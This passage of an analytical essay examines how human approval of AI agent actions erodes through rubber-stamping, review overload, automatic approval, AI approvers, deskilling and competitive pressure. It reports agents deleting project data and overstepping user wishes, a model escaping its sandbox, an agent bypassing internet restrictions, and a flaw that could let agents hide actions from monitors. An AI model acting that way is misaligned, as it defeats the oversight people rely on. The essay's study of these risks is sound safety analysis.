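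The 93% is the share of all prompts that users accept, which can differ widely from the miss rate *a*, the share of harmful prompts they accept. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 10 harmful ones, and two users each accept 930. One refuses all 10 harmful prompts and 60 harmless ones, so her *a* is 0. The other refuses 70 harmless prompts and accepts all 10 harmful ones, so his *a* is 1.

The approval study by Hossain and colleagues shows that an overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of how well people catch unsafe requests. If one request in 100 were unsafe, volunteers with the conventional prompt would accept about 91% of all requests, close to the Claude Code figure, but they would also accept more than half of the unsafe ones. Measuring *a* therefore requires knowing which requests were unsafe.

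### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Part of the increase may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude Code starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

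Interrupting and approving protect against different mistakes. A user who sees the agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, which lowers *u*, but she can't interrupt a deletion that finishes in a fraction of a second. Many interruptions have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Watching also takes more patience as agents run longer. Most turns last under a minute, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

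Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the actions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 300 actions would take two or three irreversible ones. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

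Anthropic was studying its own product and used Claude to make the classifications. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. However, some customers may have reviewed actions later, and Anthropic couldn't see those reviews.

Users can also come to trust an agent more than their evidence justifies. Suppose an agent destroys something important in one of every 1,000 sessions on average. About 47% of its users would get through 750 sessions without such a loss, and they might trust the agent because of it. But from that record, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 250.

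### Rare errors are easier to miss

Long runs of harmless requests can make people worse at noticing the harmful ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested a similar effect with simulated airport baggage screening. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

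In 1,000 images, people would therefore miss 35 of 500 common targets but 3 of 10 rare ones. The number of targets falls fifty-fold, but misses fall only about twelve-fold. Improving an AI could affect its reader in the same way. N would fall but *a* would rise, so harm would fall proportionally less than N.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, questioned whether people really fail to see rare targets. They found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many misses disappear if people can correct their last response. If so, a company could hold each approved command for a few seconds so that the administrator can cancel an approval she gave too quickly.

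Other research suggests that the problem is harder to fix. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempted remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases among mammograms did not raise detection above the level of double screening. A company can therefore use planted requests to measure how much its reviewers miss, but planting them may not reduce the misses.

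People may also miss unusual errors even when they are good at finding familiar ones. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reading a command differs from searching a picture, so these percentages may not carry over. But an administrator who reliably catches wrong folder names could still overlook a kind of error she has seen once in her career.

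### More code than people can review

When an AI produces more work than people can check, an organisation may start to rely on software to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before they are added.

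The company reached the goal after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
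| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

If the percentages and the growth in volume share the same starting point, reviewers commented on more pull requests over time, but the total grew faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. People commented on 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the later 310, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This doesn't prove that approval had become automatic, since reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment. But with twice as many pull requests to review, they had less time for each unless they took it from other work.

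He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change even fell slightly. Perhaps the human reviews that disappeared had caught few serious faults, or the AI reviewers caught the same ones. But the measure misses faulty changes that nobody reverses, including some that cause trouble months later, so the study can't rule out hidden harm.

### Handing approval to another AI

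Claude Code's "auto mode" is for people who would otherwise turn off approval prompts. A second model checks the riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward approval.

In Anthropic's tests, this approver wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so the sample leaves out any overstep that nobody noticed.

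In the first section's invented example, 20 harmful commands a year, each capable of £10,000 of damage, did £27,000 of harm when an attentive administrator read them. Suppose software that missed 17% of harmful commands replaced her, and each missed command did 80% of its possible damage because no one was watching. The harm would then be 20 × 0.17 × 0.8 × £10,000 = £27,200. This is about the same as when she was attentive, and much less than the £81,000 of harm when her attention slipped.

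The comparison favours software because software doesn't get tired. But the 17% comes from one kind of mistake, and if one copy of the approver wrongly allows a command, every other copy probably will too. Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure." After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks the user.

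Cursor, which sells another coding agent, reports that its software approver blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of conversations in this mode. Like the 93% acceptance rate, these figures don't show how many harmful actions get through.

A company could combine the two with an approval gate like the one described earlier, so that a person has to approve only the irreversible actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the administrator would see 8 prompts per 1,000 actions, provided the software correctly identifies which ones are irreversible.

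### Letting text run unread

If the administrator gets tired of copying commands into her terminal, she can write a short script that sends the AI's replies there directly. The AI's text stays the same, but each command now runs before she can read it. She may write the script for one tedious job and then keep using it.

Many agents that ask for approval also offer to stop asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the coding agent Codex asks to run a long command that replaces one word in a file. One option approves the command and stops Codex from asking again about the editing tool it uses. A user who chooses this option to save time on one edit also approves later edits with that tool, which she may never see.

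Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the reports, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a user to judge what the command would do. Among the cases where the researchers knew whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

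One user of Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. This was sensible for that one task, but the protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project by mistake.

The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, but this doesn't show how dangerous automatic approval is. In Anthropic's data, users let Claude Code run without manual approval in 20% to 40% of sessions, so 28% would be unsurprising even if automatic approval made no difference. The two figures aren't properly comparable, though, because the reports cover 13 agents and 83 of the reports describe flaws that had not demonstrably harmed anyone. People also have little reason to post a report when an approval prompt prevents damage, so the collection can't show how often prompts work.

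### Losing the skill to judge

A company can turn approval prompts back on in seconds, but restoring a reviewer's lost skill takes much longer. The best-known evidence that AI can erode professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen.

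In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95% interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But other things may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below the rate before AI arrived. A heavier workload or healthier patients could explain the declines both with and without AI. Loss of skill explains the decline with AI only if the AI failed to make up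 for it.

The study is therefore only suggestive. It measured how well doctors found growths without help, which is slightly different from checking an AI's advice and more like the administrator's task of noticing a danger that her AI hasn't mentioned. For programming, He and colleagues cite research suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode the skills people need to evaluate its output.

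As a rough estimate from the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, *a* for silent faults would rise from 0.43 to 0.83 if a company's reviewers declined from the level of the study's advanced programmers to that of its beginners. That would be an extreme decline, but it could happen even if no expert lost any skill, because the company may replace retiring experts with people who have always worked with AI and never learned to do the job alone.

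The administrator could work without the AI for one day a month to stay in practice. She would lose about a twentieth of the time the AI saves her, but the company would be able to see if her skill was declining. Her employer has to arrange this in advance, because she may not notice the decline while the AI is doing most of the work.

### Does competition turn tools into agents?

All four changes save time or money, so an organisation that resists them may fall behind one that doesn't. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this pressure makes a human-read channel unstable, because agents will have two advantages over tools.

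The first is economic. By *Amdahl's law*, the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a person spends one minute reviewing each of the AI's outputs, that minute becomes a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster.

| Time the AI takes | Time including the review | Speed-up from removing the review |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 54 seconds | 1 minute 54 seconds | 2.1 times |
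| 5.4 seconds | 1 minute 5.4 seconds | 12 times |

A company with the slowest AI in the table has little reason to remove the reviewer, but one with the fastest could do twelve times as much work without the reviewer. Gwern adds that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and lose skill until they introduce more errors than they correct. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, human judgement at first improved the programs' play. Gwern writes that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move.

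Gwern also argues that agents will be better at answering questions. An AI that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think, and which experiment or search to run next will learn more than one that can't. It can still do anything a tool can by taking no action except talking. A company that wants the best advice would therefore choose an agent even if it never lets the agent act.

The economic argument for removing human reviewers is strong where people review everything, but much weaker where they review only a few steps. If 0.8% of the fastest AI's outputs need a one-minute review, the average delay is about half a second per output, and removing the reviewer would make the process only about 9% faster. Selective review leaves most actions to software, so Gwern would be right about those, but a company could still have a person check irreversible steps without slowing the process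 much.

Chess is also a poor guide to reviewing irreversible steps. A chess player who overrides a better program loses on average, because every move counts towards the result. A reviewer is useful if she occasionally stops a disaster, even if her other refusals waste a little time. She becomes a burden when her refusals do more harm than they prevent, which depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well she can tell.

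The argument about intelligence doesn't require removing the reader either. An AI can choose its own training examples or decide how long to think without access to the company's servers, and its final answer can still go to a person. Web searches and laboratory experiments are harder to separate from direct action because they affect the world while the AI is still working out its answer.

Gwern accepts that the move to agents may slow or stop because of regulation, or because people fear rare disasters or many systems failing together, but expects the pressure to adopt agents to continue. The growth of automatic approval fits that prediction.

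### Putting the barrier back

People sometimes restore a barrier after seeing what happens without it. Replit separated its live and development databases after its agent deleted Lemkin's data. After the 2010 flash crash, American regulators introduced pauses in the trading of individual shares, even though trading firms compete on speed. The pauses applied to everyone trading a share, so no firm fell behind its rivals by waiting, as a company that slows down alone can.

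OpenAI has slowed its work twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) The wording seems to have left staff free to use the models for written answers, which would have put a person back between the AI's text and its effects. OpenAI's conditions for ending the pause were to confirm that it had closed the gap in its restrictions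 and to carry out further security tests.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that internal use of the models resumed the same day. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before resuming.

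The episode counts against the strongest version of Gwern's argument, since a leading company stopped profitable work while its rivals could continue. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI ended it by blocking internet access, repairing software and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. These measures make it harder for agents to do damage, but they don't require a person to read what agents write before it takes effect. They may also have gaps. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed that a review earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.
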